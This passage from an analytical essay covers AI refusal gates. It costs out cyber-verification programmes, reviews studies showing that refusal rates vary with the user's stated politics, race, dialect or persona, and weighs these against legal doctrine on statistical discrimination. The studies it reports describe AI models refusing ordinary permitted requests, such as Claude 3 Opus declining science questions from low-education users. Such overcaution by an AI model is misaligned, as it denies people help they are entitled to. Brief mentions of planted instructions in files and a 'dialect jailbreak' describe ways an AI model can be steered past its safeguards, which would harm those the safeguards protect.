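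### What verification is worth

To estimate the value of such a programme, suppose that defenders send 900 of the 9,900 harmless requests in the running example and other people send the remaining 9,000. Alarming wording appears in 60 per cent of the defenders' requests and 5 per cent of the others'. That is 540 requests from defenders and 450 from other people, the same total of 990 as before. A gate that refuses on the wording therefore refuses defenders 12 times as often as other harmless askers.

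Now suppose the gate lets through requests from verified defenders, whatever their wording. One of the 80 harmful requests with alarming wording also gets through, because an employee of an approved firm is dishonest or someone has stolen an account. The table gives the total cost at a cost ratio of 100.

| Policy | Harmful requests answered | Defenders' requests refused | Other harmless requests refused | Total cost |
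|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse on wording | 20 | 540 | 450 | 2,990 |
| Answer all defenders, all verified | 21 | 0 | 450 | 2,550 |
| Answer verified defenders, half verified | 21 | 270 | 450 | 2,820 |

The general formula is

saving = 540 × share of defenders' requests from verified accounts − cost ratio × extra harmful requests answered

If every defender is verified and the cost ratio is 100, the programme is better than having none as long as it lets through no more than five extra harmful requests.

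The saving would be smaller if it accounted for the time applicants spend on forms and the privacy they give up. Anthropic, for instance, requires most participants to let it retain their data to look for misuse. But retention may also reduce how many harmful requests get through, because an insider who knows the company keeps records has more to lose.

If one harmful answer counts as much as 1,000 refusals of legitimate requests, the best policy without verification is to refuse everything, for a total loss of 9,900. Answering all 900 requests from defenders would reduce that loss by 900, but a single extra harmful answer would add 1,000, so verification would be worthwhile only if it were more reliable. This is a good reason for tiers, with stronger checks for users who could do more damage once approved. Both companies do ask for more before they allow offensive work.

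Campbell and colleagues worry that a statement of authorisation in an autonomous security agent's instructions might itself provoke refusals. Verification also avoids this problem, because an agent running on an approved account doesn't need such a statement. However, the agent has as much freedom as the account, even when an attacker has planted instructions in a file it reads.

### Who can't get verified

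The calculation assumes that defenders can prove who they are. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and individuals must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic's programme also excludes free accounts, and its identity check requires individuals to have a government-issued photo ID.

Institutional affiliation matters even more than documents. A freelance penetration tester can't apply to either company as an individual for the tier that covers the job. A testing firm founded six months ago may fail Anthropic's evidence rules however skilled its staff are. Self-taught defenders may be just as legitimate as van de Meer but have no twenty-year-old blog to offer as evidence. For them, the credential is another proxy, because it measures how visible and well connected a defender is as well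 as how trustworthy.

Verification can also make things worse for people who remain unverified. Once all the defenders in the example have verified accounts, 79 harmful and 450 harmless requests with alarming wording remain in the ordinary pool. The odds of harm among them are about 1 to 6, compared with 1 to 12 before. If answering a harmful request counts as 10 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the gate should have answered everyone before verification but should now refuse unverified askers who use alarming words. The total loss falls from 1,000 to 660, but the gate refuses 450 harmless requests that it would have answered without the programme.

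If only half the defenders' requests came from verified accounts, the odds in the ordinary pool would be about 1 to 9, still high enough for the gate to refuse. The new refusals would include the 270 requests from unverified defenders. A provider could avoid this by promising not to tighten the default, but it would give up part of the saving.

It isn't clear whether this has happened in practice. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) presents the strict default and the programme as parts of one policy. Anthropic's general models "block most cyber work", and defenders who need more access can apply. But Anthropic might have chosen the same default without a programme, because the models had become more dangerous.

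Approved users can also lose access because of errors in the verification process. OpenAI removed some individuals' access to Blue after it found a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not guarantee that they would regain access.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access lets AI companies influence which defenders can use the most advanced tools. A security firm with access may have an advantage over a competitor without it. Selective access could also make defenders less safe if attackers turn to models without such restrictions, as Campbell and colleagues expect, while a small hospital waits for approval or never applies.

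Both companies have tried to reach defenders who have little money. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for groups such as water utilities, community banks and open-source maintainers. OpenAI had already approved about 2,000 organisations and workspaces when it announced the commitment in September. Applicants for subsidised access still have to pass the checks.

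In *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission*, Anthropic (2026) offers open-source projects free, regular security scans by its strongest models. Maintainers receive a list of flaws instead of a less restricted model, so Anthropic has less reason to worry about what else they might do with such a model. This approach suits routine work on known software, but it is much less useful to a student defender who has just found an unfamiliar program on a server and needs to know how the program survives a restart.

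## How refusal rates differ by group

A provider that verifies accounts has some reliable information about who is asking. Without verification, refusal decisions can draw only on hints, such as a user's remark about being 15 or voting Republican. Chatbots with a memory feature can carry these details into later conversations. If the details affect what a model refuses, it may answer one person and refuse another who sends the same request.

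Researchers have used three designs to test whether refusal rates differ by group. The designs are easy to confuse because each can produce a headline like "models refuse Muslims more often". In the asker design, the user belongs to the group ("I'm Muslim. Is this joke offensive?"). In the persona design, the model has to answer as a member of the group would ("Would a Muslim find this joke offensive?"). In the subject design, the text is about the group ("Write a joke about Muslims."). A refusal necessarily turns away a Muslim only in the asker design. Anyone might send the persona question, and refusing to write the joke may spare Muslims some ridicule.

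### When the group is the asker

*ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) studied GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. Each conversation began with a five-sentence autobiography of an invented user, followed by a request. GPT-3.5 wrote five autobiographies for each group. The groups covered politics, gender, ethnicity, age and support for each team in the National Football League (NFL). Some requests were for censored information, such as how people cheat on tests, and others were for left-leaning or right-leaning political arguments. GPT-4o labelled the refusals among more than 225,000 replies.

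Stated politics had a large effect on the political requests. The table shows the percentage that GPT-3.5 refused.

| Request | Conservative asker | Liberal asker |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | 44 | 76 |
| Left-leaning | 68 | 40 |

Conservative and liberal users had similar average refusal rates overall, at 56 and 58 per cent, but both had trouble getting arguments for the other side. Harm can hardly explain this, since a defence of gun control is no more dangerous when a conservative asks for it than when a liberal does. When users asked for censored information, where harm is a real concern, their stated politics made no significant difference to the average refusal rate.

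GPT-3.5 refused requests for censored information more often from women than from men, more often from Asian Americans than from other ethnic groups, and least often from the oldest users, aged 55 to 64. But Li and colleagues also compared two sets of biographies of Black users with each other, and did the same for White users. Refusal rates for censored information differed significantly even between sets for the same group, so some of the apparent effect of ethnicity may come from incidental details in the biographies. The biographies also differed systematically between groups. For example, only women's mentioned gender.

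The football result depends on a measure of how closely a group's refusals resemble those of declared conservatives:

score = correlation with conservatives' refusals − correlation with liberals' refusals

Each correlation compares refusal rates request by request. Black, female and younger users scored closer to liberals than White, male and older users did, in line with American voting patterns. Among NFL teams, the score correlated at 0.42 with how Republican the team's real fans are. GPT-3.5 was apparently inferring users' politics from the team they supported, although this correlation accounts for only about 18 per cent of the variation between teams.

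The model refused Los Angeles Chargers fans most often in all three categories, and politics doesn't explain why. Compared with Philadelphia Eagles fans, they had 5 per cent more refusals on censored information, 7 per cent more on right-leaning requests and 10 per cent more on left-leaning ones. One of the 32 teams had to have the most refusals, and with only five biographies per team, the result could be due to a quirk in how the Chargers biographies were written.

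All of these figures come from borderline requests. Li and colleagues kept a request only if GPT-3.5 refused it for some but not all of 22 trial biographies. A biography can't change the outcome of a request that the model always answers or always refuses, so the gaps across ordinary use would have been much smaller.

A user's biography can affect refusal rates even when the questions are harmless. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three models on multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11 per cent of the questions when the biography described a foreigner with little education and limited English, compared with 3.6 per cent when there was no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such increase. Claude sometimes wrote that a question seemed to lie outside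 the user's life experience, so it was using the biography as a proxy for competence and perhaps also for danger.

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, ran the closest thing to a replication on current models. They created 2,700 user biographies that varied in politics, race, gender, age and education, and followed each one with the same survey questions on topics such as abortion and immigration. The model had to choose a rating on a five-point scale. The table shows the percentage of first attempts refused by the three models whose refusal rates differed most clearly by the user's politics.

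| Model | Liberal asker | Neutral asker | Conservative asker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.2 | 11.9 | 25.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.1 | 7.0 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (older) | 21.2 | 33.3 | 34.6 |

All three models refused conservatives more often than liberals, by 9 to 13 points. GPT-3.5's refusals had roughly evened out between left-leaning and right-leaning requests. Other models showed much less sign of a gap. GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4 per cent of the questions, with no gap above 5 points for any attribute, and five other open models refused less than 1 per cent.

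These refusals are mostly about whether a chatbot should express political opinions. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72 per cent of the questions on abortion, even though a rating on a survey scale is unlikely to help anyone commit a crime. The results show that a model can respond differently depending on who is asking, but they are weak evidence of how it would treat the same people if they asked about malware.

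Race had a less consistent effect than politics. Claude Haiku 5.5 (22.0 per cent) and Llama 4 Scout (11.9 per cent) refused White users most often. Of the ten racial groups, Llama 3.1 8B refused Indigenous users most often (43 per cent) and White users second least often. In both Llama models, gender, age and education made less difference than race or politics.

### Dialect and language

People rarely tell a chatbot their race, but their wording may suggest it. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked the open model Gemma-3-12B to complete about 2,200 sentence fragments from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts began with a statement that the user was a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive and needed help. Others omitted this statement and gave the instruction in African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English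 of Singapore. A control gave it in standard English.

Changing only "White" to "Black" in the user's statement raised the chance of a refusal by 7.5 percentage points. Prompts written in dialect were refused far less often than prompts that stated the user's identity, an effect Haq and Saldías call a "dialect jailbreak".

The model avoided the task 630 times when users said they were Black, 116 times when the instruction was in African American English, and 95 times in the standard English control. It avoided the task slightly more often with African American English than with standard English, which suggests that refusals fell because the prompt left out the sentence about the user's race, not because of the dialect.

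Of the 1,743 of these replies that Haq and Saldías counted, only 38 were outright refusals, and users who said they were White received the most of those. The rest were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt. That is a fairly natural response to an incomplete sentence, but this doesn't explain why Black users received it more often.

Two other studies found more refusals of prompts in African American English, but neither isolates the effect of dialect across a range of models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), only Llama-3.1-8B refused often enough to matter. After training meant to make it fairer, it still refused 5.5 per cent of prompts in African American English, compared with 2.9 per cent in standard English.

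*Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) describes using language models to find themes in interviews with survivors of gun violence. The models refused 44 per cent of the requests on average. Explicit language and African American English, especially one racial slur, almost guaranteed a refusal, even though the speakers weren't using the slur as an insult. But the interviews were also graphic, and without versions of the same interviews in standard English, we can't tell how much the dialect contributed. The requests came from researchers, so the survivors' wording led to refusals for a different group.

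Refusal rates differ more clearly between languages for harmful requests than for harmless ones. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that models refuse harmful prompts less often in languages with little training data. In those languages, models refused an average of 9.8 per cent of harmless prompts, a much lower rate than for harmful ones.

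*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) translated components of prompts into other languages, including Spanish and Chinese, and found no detectable effect on refusals of harmless items in any of four models. But each comparison had only about 50 items, and the estimates ranged from −8 to +6 points, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. *PowerBench* (2026) cites research that also found no clear difference in refusals of harmless prompts between English and African languages.

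*Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an exception in which English speakers were at a disadvantage. GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. More than 60 per cent of the refusals concerned race or ethnicity, and the model refused 17.8 per cent of the English prompts about a "Black person". Because the content was the same in both languages, sensitivity to particular English words would explain this better than a judgement about the content. Google's Gemini refused none of the prompts in either language.

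### When the model answers as a persona

In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 open models how a member of a given group would label a text. They used 15 personas, including a Black person, a transgender woman, an atheist and a physically disabled person. The models had to say whether one sentence followed from another, or rate how polite or offensive a text was. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so the researchers drew ten random combinations of persona and wording for each text, which gave 30,000 to 50,000 prompts per task.

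The choice of model affected refusal rates most. On the offensiveness task, they ranged from 0 for Qwen2.5-32B to 87 per cent for Llama2-13B. The task had the next largest effect, with average refusal rates of 1.4 per cent for logic, 5.6 per cent for politeness and 14.7 per cent for offensiveness. Persona had a smaller effect, with rates averaged over tasks and models ranging from 4.2 per cent for an able-bodied person to 14.7 per cent for a Black person. The wording of the prompt had the least effect.

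Prompts with a White persona had the second-highest refusal rate, at 12.3 per cent, so the models seem to have reacted to the mention of race more than to a group's disadvantage. Mentioning any group could also make a large difference. On the offensiveness task, Qwen1.5-32B refused 17 per cent of the prompts with a persona and none without one. Asking whether a Black person would find a text offensive invites a generalisation about Black people, and some human respondents would also decline to answer. These rates don't measure how the models treat Black users.

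The refusal counts may also include some ordinary answers. Some prompts were yes-or-no questions of the form "Would a Black person classify...", and the program that detected refusals counted any reply beginning with "No," as a refusal.

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that personas matter less as models become more capable. In the Llama family, refusals on the offensiveness task fell from 87 per cent for Llama2-13B to 23 per cent for Llama3-8B, 6 per cent for Llama3.1-8B and 0.1 per cent for Llama3.2-3B. Llama3.2-3B is the smallest of the four, so newer training explains the fall better than greater capability does. In Google's Gemma family, refusals rose from 0.2 per cent for Gemma-7B to 13 per cent for Gemma2-9B. When a model refuses almost nothing, its refusal rates can barely differ between personas, whatever associations it has learned.

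### When the group is the subject

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 800 templates for hateful requests, such as a blog post arguing that a group doesn't deserve education. They filled each template with 41 groups and tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Developers want models to refuse these requests, so a group with a low refusal rate gets less protection.

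All three models refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. Refusal rates for Christians and atheists were also among the lowest. Requests about Mexicans had one of the three highest refusal rates among nationalities in every model, while those about Americans, Canadians and the French had some of the lowest. Llama and Gemini refused more often for transgender people than for men or women.

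GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender. Cramér's V measures how strongly two variables are related, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). For the target's gender and the type of response, the published test results imply a value of about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.33 for Llama. For nationality, the values are about 0.17 and 0.22. The three larger values are modest, but the large number of prompts makes them hard to attribute to chance.

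Swapping one group for another keeps the rest of the sentence fixed. Many tests instead use a different collection of statements about each group, and one collection may contain more hateful statements than another. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, adjusted for this in their audit of 21 open models. For each group, they calculated

adjusted rate = (refusal rate on harmful prompts × share of harmful prompts in the whole test) + (refusal rate on harmless prompts × share of harmless prompts in the whole test)

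Suppose a model refuses 50 per cent of harmful prompts and 10 per cent of harmless ones, whichever group they mention. If 60 per cent of the prompts about one group are harmful and 40 per cent of those about another, the raw refusal rates are 34 per cent for the first group and 26 per cent for the second. If half the prompts in the whole test are harmful, adjusting both groups to that share gives each a refusal rate of 30 per cent.

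In the audit, adjusting for the mix of harmful and harmless prompts changed refusal rates very little. In the group-by-group results for ToxiGen, a large collection of machine-written statements about 13 groups, no rate moved by more than 1.2 points, although the paper's text gives 2.16 points for one model. An uneven mix therefore can't explain any large gap in that test.

Refusal rates also differed among the harmless statements alone. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3 per cent of those that mentioned Jews and 11.5 per cent of those that mentioned Latinos, compared with 8.6 per cent of all harmless statements. In one case, a user wrote about being proud to be Jewish, and Llama-3-8B replied that it couldn't give a response that might seem discriminatory. Such refusals might protect Jews from hateful text in other cases, but this one denied a Jewish user a response.

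The statements about Jews and Latinos differed in more than the group they named. The adjustment accounts for whether a statement is harmful but not for its topic or tone, which could also have affected refusals. Refusal rates varied far more by model than by group. On the same harmless statements, they ranged from 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 50 per cent for Airavata, a model developed for India.

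Tests with photographs show a similar split between models. In *VISTA* (2026), Qwen2-VL refused 51 per cent of questions about Asian people and 35 per cent about Black people. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 65 per cent of questions about Asian people and 49 per cent about Middle Eastern people. The other four models refused at most 2.2 per cent of questions about any group. Qwen2-VL mostly replied that one shouldn't judge people by their appearance, which doesn't explain why it refused more often when the person was Asian.

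### Which gaps remain when the request is fixed

A user's stated politics has the best-established effect on refusal rates, because it changed how often models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta refused the same questions. The difference was around 30 percentage points on borderline political requests in GPT-3.5 and about 10 points in the two current models that showed it clearly. There is no comparable evidence that a user's politics affects refusals of requests for dangerous information.

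Stating a race can also change refusal rates by several points, but the group that fares worst varies from model to model. If models had a consistent belief about which groups are dangerous, the order would be more stable. In Haq and Saldías's experiment, the dialect gap nearly vanishes when dialect prompts are compared with standard English prompts that include no biography. All three models refused hateful requests about Jews and Muslims at high rates, but such requests can't be held completely constant across groups, because changing the target changes what the text says.

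Much of the evidence for large racial gaps comes from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024 that is cheap to test. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had several models answer a survey on abortion stigma as 627 invented personas, and only Llama 3.1 8B refused. It refused for 8 to 10 per cent of the personas, including 8 per cent of the White ones and 75 per cent of those whose race was "Other". Some refusals cited the persona's age, since the survey involved a minor. Results like these are a poor guide to models that rarely refuse such tasks.

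None of these experiments measures how often models refuse real members of a group, which also depends on what those people ask. In the 10,000-request example, a gate based only on wording refused defenders 12 times as often as other harmless users, yet an experiment with fixed requests would show no gap. Measuring such gaps requires records of real conversations, and Li and colleagues suggested in 2024 that researchers with access to those records look for them.

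## When refusing on a proxy is unfair

A large gap between groups in those records wouldn't by itself make the refusals unfair, because one group might ask for more dangerous things. But an accurate gate can still be unfair, and courts have rejected some generalisations that they accepted as true.

In 1976, the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that set a higher drinking age for men than for women. The state's figures suggested that young men were over ten times as likely as young women to cause a drunk-driving accident. The Court still thought it unfair to group the many men who didn't drive drunk with the few who did. In 1978, it ruled against a Los Angeles employer that charged women more for their pensions because women live longer. The Court agreed that they do, but objected that not every woman outlives every man.

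In *Statistical Discrimination*, Starr (2023) finds that such cases share the principle that a true statistic about a group can't excuse otherwise illegal discrimination. The principle applies mainly to race and sex. Universities may still select students by grades, although grades predict success imperfectly, so something besides imperfect prediction must make some proxies unfair.

### Judging people by what others do

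One explanation is that each person has a right to be treated as an individual, an idea that Starr considers central to the Court's decisions. A malware analyst who has never attacked anyone could object on the same grounds when a model refuses to answer because other people misuse the information.

But every judgement from evidence generalises. *SFFA and the Wrong of Race-Based Statistical Discrimination* discusses the rule that bars commercial airline pilots over 65. Airlines could test each older pilot's eyesight instead, but they would still be assuming that a laboratory result predicts what the pilot will see in the cockpit next month. Likewise, even if a gate used the analyst's whole career history, its decision would still rest on how people with such careers usually behave.

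In *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, Beeghly (2018) argues that a failure to treat people as individuals can't explain wrongful stereotyping in general. Depending on how one interprets the idea, it either misses some wrongful cases or fails to explain why they are wrong. Liu and Liang (2020) add that purely statistical evidence can support a judgement better than evidence about the individual does. For example, the rate of misuse among similar accounts may be more informative than a user's own promise to behave.

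The narrower complaint that a decision-maker ignored better, easily obtained evidence still stands. In *Orr v. Orr* (1979), the Supreme Court saw no reason for Alabama to use sex as a proxy for financial need in alimony cases, because the state's courts already held hearings on each couple's finances. The Harvard note doubts that this reasoning explains the Court's later ban on race-conscious college admissions, which it reads as a matter of justice instead of convenience. But I don't think that doubt is enough to dismiss the complaint for most refusals.

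Suppose the analyst has spent twenty messages cleaning up a server with a model's help, pasting in the alert, listing the affected machines and asking how to isolate them. The analyst then asks how the malware survives a restart, and a classifier that reads only the latest message blocks the question. The earlier messages are better evidence, and using them requires no form or identity check.

Whether that evidence is worth reading depends on how much effort it takes to read and how often it misleads. In the 10,000-request example, the gate flags 1,070 requests, of which 990 are harmless. Suppose a second model rereads each flagged request with the whole conversation. If a false refusal counts as a loss of one unit and each rereading as a hundredth of a unit, the rereadings total about 11 units. If the second model correctly clears half of the harmless requests, it saves 495 units. If it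 also clears two harmful ones, each counted as 100 units, it loses 200, leaving a net gain of 284. If it clears five harmful ones, the gain disappears.

The complaint is therefore weaker where attackers can easily fake the context. A one-line claim of authorisation may not be good evidence, so a gate that disregards it may not be losing anything useful. Twenty messages of clean-up work are harder to fake, though a patient attacker could still fake them.

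Collecting better evidence can also invade the privacy of the person it helps. The Harvard note describes devices that let car insurers record how people brake and use their phones, so they can rely less on age or sex. A gate that read months of someone's conversations would similarly rely less on proxies and make fewer mistakes, but some people would rather put up with the mistakes than have their conversations read.

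### Adding to an existing disadvantage

Some legal scholars care more about whether a practice deepens inequality between groups than about how it treats individuals. Starr's main example is a settlement for retired American football players with brain injuries. Its administrators compared each player's cognitive test scores with the normal range for his racial group. Average scores were lower among Black players, so a Black player had to be more seriously impaired than a white player to qualify for the same payment.

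Claude 3 Opus refused more science questions when the user's biography described a foreigner with little education and limited English. Such a person may have no teacher or doctor to ask instead, so a refusal can do them more harm than it would do a graduate.

One reply is that a proper weighing of the two errors already accounts for this. If a harmful answer is normally 100 times as bad as a false refusal, but a false refusal hurts these users three times as much, the ratio falls to about 33, and the gate should refuse them only when the odds of harm exceed 1 to 33. But this adjustment gives equal losses equal weight, whether the person is rich or poor. People who give priority to the worse off would raise the threshold further.

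A more troublesome reply is that the victims of misuse may be disadvantaged too. A gate that is more lenient with questions about immigration paperwork will help migrants who can't afford a lawyer, but it may also help the fraudsters who prey on them. People who want to protect migrants therefore need to estimate both effects before they can decide how strict the gate should be.

Refusal rates are a poor measure of how refusals affect people. Narayanan (2026) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. A gap of five percentage points in refusal rates for medical questions could easily matter more than a gap of fifty points for football questions.

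### Refusals that demean

A refusal can also be wrong because of what it implies. In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, Hellman (2025) argues that race and sex deserve special protection because treating people differently based on these traits is more likely to demean them than treating them differently based on, say, the first letter of their surname.

The death-penalty case *Buck v. Davis* (2017) shows how judging someone by a proxy can be unfair. An expert had testified that the defendant's race put him at higher statistical risk of future violence, though the expert concluded that he was not dangerous. The Supreme Court held that introducing this testimony was a serious error because it appealed to a stereotype of Black men as prone to violence, and said that even a little such testimony can do great harm.

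Suppose a model explains how to store fertiliser to a user who mentions a church garden, but refuses a user who mentions a mosque garden. The second user loses little in practice, since they can find the instructions elsewhere in two minutes, but the refusal still treats an ordinary gardener as a possible bomber because of their religion.

Hellman thinks discrimination depends on whether a trait caused the treatment, whatever anyone's reasons were, so a machine-learning system can discriminate. This answers a sceptic who objects that the model means nothing by the refusal. A stronger objection is that the user never sees the answer the other gardener got. An employer who secretly throws away women's applications arguably demeans them even if they never find out, but it is easier to believe that people can unknowingly lose out than that they can unknowingly be insulted.

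The phrasing of a refusal matters a good deal on this ground, unlike on the others. "I can't help with that" implies less about the gardener than a warning about terrorism. A bland refusal would be less insulting to the gardener but no more helpful.

### Traits people can't change

Unlike a speeding fine, which a driver can avoid by slowing down, a penalty for being born in the wrong country is unavoidable. The Supreme Court relied on a related idea in *Bearden v. Georgia* (1983), where a man had lost his job and couldn't pay what he owed under his probation. Georgia cited studies linking poverty to reoffending. The Court didn't dispute them, but it held that the state couldn't justify imprisoning someone who had genuinely tried to pay by lumping him together with other poor people.

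The equivalent for a gate might be refusing people who write awkwardly in a second language. They could eventually improve, but not before they need an answer.

However, using a trait isn't necessarily unfair just because people can't change it. Pilots can't avoid turning 65, and a 15-year-old who asks a chatbot how to mix strong cocktails can't choose to be an adult. Few people object to an age limit in either case, perhaps because everyone who lives long enough passes through the same ages. Being able to change a trait isn't enough to make its use fair, either. People can change or hide their religion, but a gate that rewarded them for doing so would be worse as a result.

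How much someone has to give up to avoid the refusal matters more. Someone asking about a computer program loses almost nothing by replacing "kill" with "stop", but leaving a disability out of a medical question may make the answer useless.

### Correlations that injustice produced

Injustice can make a proxy accurate. Suppose banks have long turned away people from certain neighbourhoods, who therefore rely on cash and prepaid cards. Money launderers use cash and prepaid cards too. A model that refuses questions about moving money without a bank account might be responding to a real difference in risk, but many of the people it refuses would be those the banks had already turned away.

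Starr warns that if courts accepted such statistics as an excuse, existing disparities could justify further discrimination, which would widen them. The next victim of money laundering is harmed just as much whatever the history of the correlation, and that is a good reason not to ignore the risk. But it doesn't show that people whom banks have excluded should bear the burden of reducing it, since a provider could pay for a more precise test instead.

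Injustice can also make a group look riskier than it is. If reviewers check messages in one dialect more often, they will find more violations in it even when its speakers are no more likely to misuse a model. A gate trained on those findings would be a case of inaccurate statistical discrimination, and a provider could object to it for its inaccuracy alone.

*SFFA and the Wrong of Race-Based Statistical Discrimination* gives a different reason to reject even accurate racial generalisations. It proposes a "racial equality axiom" that race produces morally relevant traits only through how society treats people. Someone who relies on a racial generalisation risks treating race as if it mattered in itself.

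But statistical discrimination doesn't require that belief. In the note's example, ice cream consumption can help predict drownings without causing any. An employer could likewise use race as a predictor while accepting the axiom. The note answers that such an employer will still misjudge some individuals because of race. That is true, but every proxy misjudges some individuals, so explaining why errors based on race are worse seems to require something like Hellman's point about demeaning people.

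### When a feature stands in for a group

A gate that never receives a user's race or religion can still respond to a feature closely connected with either. Lawyers call such a feature a proxy for the protected trait. The word "exploit", by contrast, can be a proxy for harm without being a proxy for any social group.

Hellman sorts existing accounts of what makes a feature a proxy for a protected trait into three families. On a statistical account by the legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, the feature must predict the outcome only because it correlates with the trait. In their example, a life insurer's algorithm uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership predicts claims only because members tend to have the disease.

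This account doesn't cover a lender that uses postcodes and so excludes many Black borrowers, because postcodes also predict repayment through wealth and income. A historical account does cover it, because past discrimination helps to explain where people live. But the historical account doesn't easily cover the Facebook group, because patients might have formed it even in a perfectly just society.

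Under US constitutional law, discrimination depends on intent. In 1979, the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts rule that favoured veterans for state jobs, at a time when almost 98 per cent of veterans were men. It held that the rule was sex discrimination only if legislators had chosen it because of its effect on women, not merely in spite of it. By that standard, a gate would almost never count as using a proxy for a protected trait unless somebody had designed it to.

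Hellman thinks each account describes a real use of the word, but that the more important question is whether we should treat the feature as if it were the protected trait. That depends on why the trait is protected. She thinks it is protected because using it can demean people, so she asks whether using the feature would convey much the same thing. Rejecting graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, conveys much the same thing as rejecting women. Favouring applicants whose parents didn't attend college doesn't convey what favouring a race would, even if a university does it to admit more Black students. Postcodes fall in between, because many people know the history of racial exclusion in lending.

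By this test, "my mosque" stands in for religion, and African American English probably stands in for race, since many people associate the dialect with Black speakers. "Payload" doesn't stand in for any protected trait. The test is less helpful with features that only a computer would notice. If a gate responded to a punctuation pattern that happened to be common among Muslim users, those users would get fewer answers, even though nobody would recognise the pattern as a comment on Muslims.

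### Vocabularies and professions

People who use the same words don't necessarily form a social group, since most of them will soon ask about something else. Refusing because of a word can be wasteful or careless, but it doesn't usually mark anyone as a lesser kind of person.

The difference shrinks when one profession depends on the vocabulary. Robert White, a bankruptcy lawyer, sued the payments company Square over terms that barred users from accepting payments for bankruptcy work. Square argued that its restriction applied "not to people, but to transactions", so White could still open an account. A developer could likewise defend a gate by saying that malware analysts may ask about anything except malware. In both cases, the person still couldn't use the service for their job.

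When the case reached the California Supreme Court as *White v. Square, Inc.* (2019), Justice Liu wrote that White could sue without first signing up. The court took no view on whether the law forbids discrimination by occupation. There are good reasons to treat occupation differently. Analysts choose their work, it carries little stigma, and many can prove to a provider what they do. Their main complaint is that the gate doesn't take good evidence into account and slows them down.

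A burden on a profession resembles a burden on a protected group when those conditions fail. For example, a gate that refuses questions about prostitution might refuse sex workers who ask how to screen out dangerous clients. Most of the people affected would probably be women, the refusal would repeat a familiar insult, and proving their occupation could expose them to arrest. They could make nearly every complaint a protected group could, even though the gate responds only to a topic.

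### What US law covers

The constitutional cases restrict governments, and the main federal civil rights statutes cover particular fields such as employment and housing. A chatbot that declines to explain malware isn't making an employment or housing decision. Even within employment, the law can be hard to apply to software. *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* (Swisher, 2026) describes Derek Mobley's lawsuit over AI screening that allegedly rejected him for more than a hundred jobs. A court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, but his claims about unequal effects were still pending when Swisher wrote.

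Section 1981, a federal law, may come closer to covering chatbots. Starr explains that it forbids racial discrimination in private contracts, including in the benefits they provide. A paid subscription is a contract, so a subscriber who got fewer answers because of race might have a claim. The subscriber would have to show that the model would have answered if not for race. Sending the same request with only the stated race changed could help show this.

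Federal law on public accommodations, such as restaurants and hotels, seems less promising. *The Customer Caste* reports that courts have allowed businesses to give customers inferior service because of their race. If that is lawful in a restaurant, a chatbot that sends some users to a weaker model would be hard to challenge.

California's Unruh Civil Rights Act is broader. Its protected traits include race, religion, disability and primary language, and *White v. Square* confirmed that it applies to online businesses. A user whom a model refuses for mentioning a mosque might therefore have a case. A gate that responds only to wording is probably safer from challenge, because a neutral policy's unequal effect isn't enough on its own to infer intentional discrimination under the act, according to a case summary from Justia. The act also doesn't list politics, although users' stated politics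 has the best-documented effect on refusals. In 2019, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law counted only five states whose public accommodations laws applied to online businesses.

Rules against unequal effects, known as disparate impact, are getting weaker. McGuireWoods' *DOJ Promulgates Final Rule Removing Disparate Impact Regulations Under Title VI* (2025) reports that the Justice Department removed such rules for recipients of federal funding in December 2025. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* reports that the health department did the same in July 2026. These changes matter more for a hospital's chatbot than for one run by an organization that receives no federal funding.

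A new Colorado law also drops an earlier duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). From January 2027, the law will cover only automated systems used for "consequential decisions" about people. An ordinary refusal to answer a question seems unlikely to count as such a decision.

Swisher proposes a test that doesn't depend on intent. It uses mutual information, which measures how much one fact reveals about another. If an AI system recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants, its recommendation carries about 0.28 bits of information about an applicant's race, on a scale where 0 reveals nothing and 1 reveals race completely. If the figure were above a ceiling of perhaps 0.1 bits, the company would have to justify the system.

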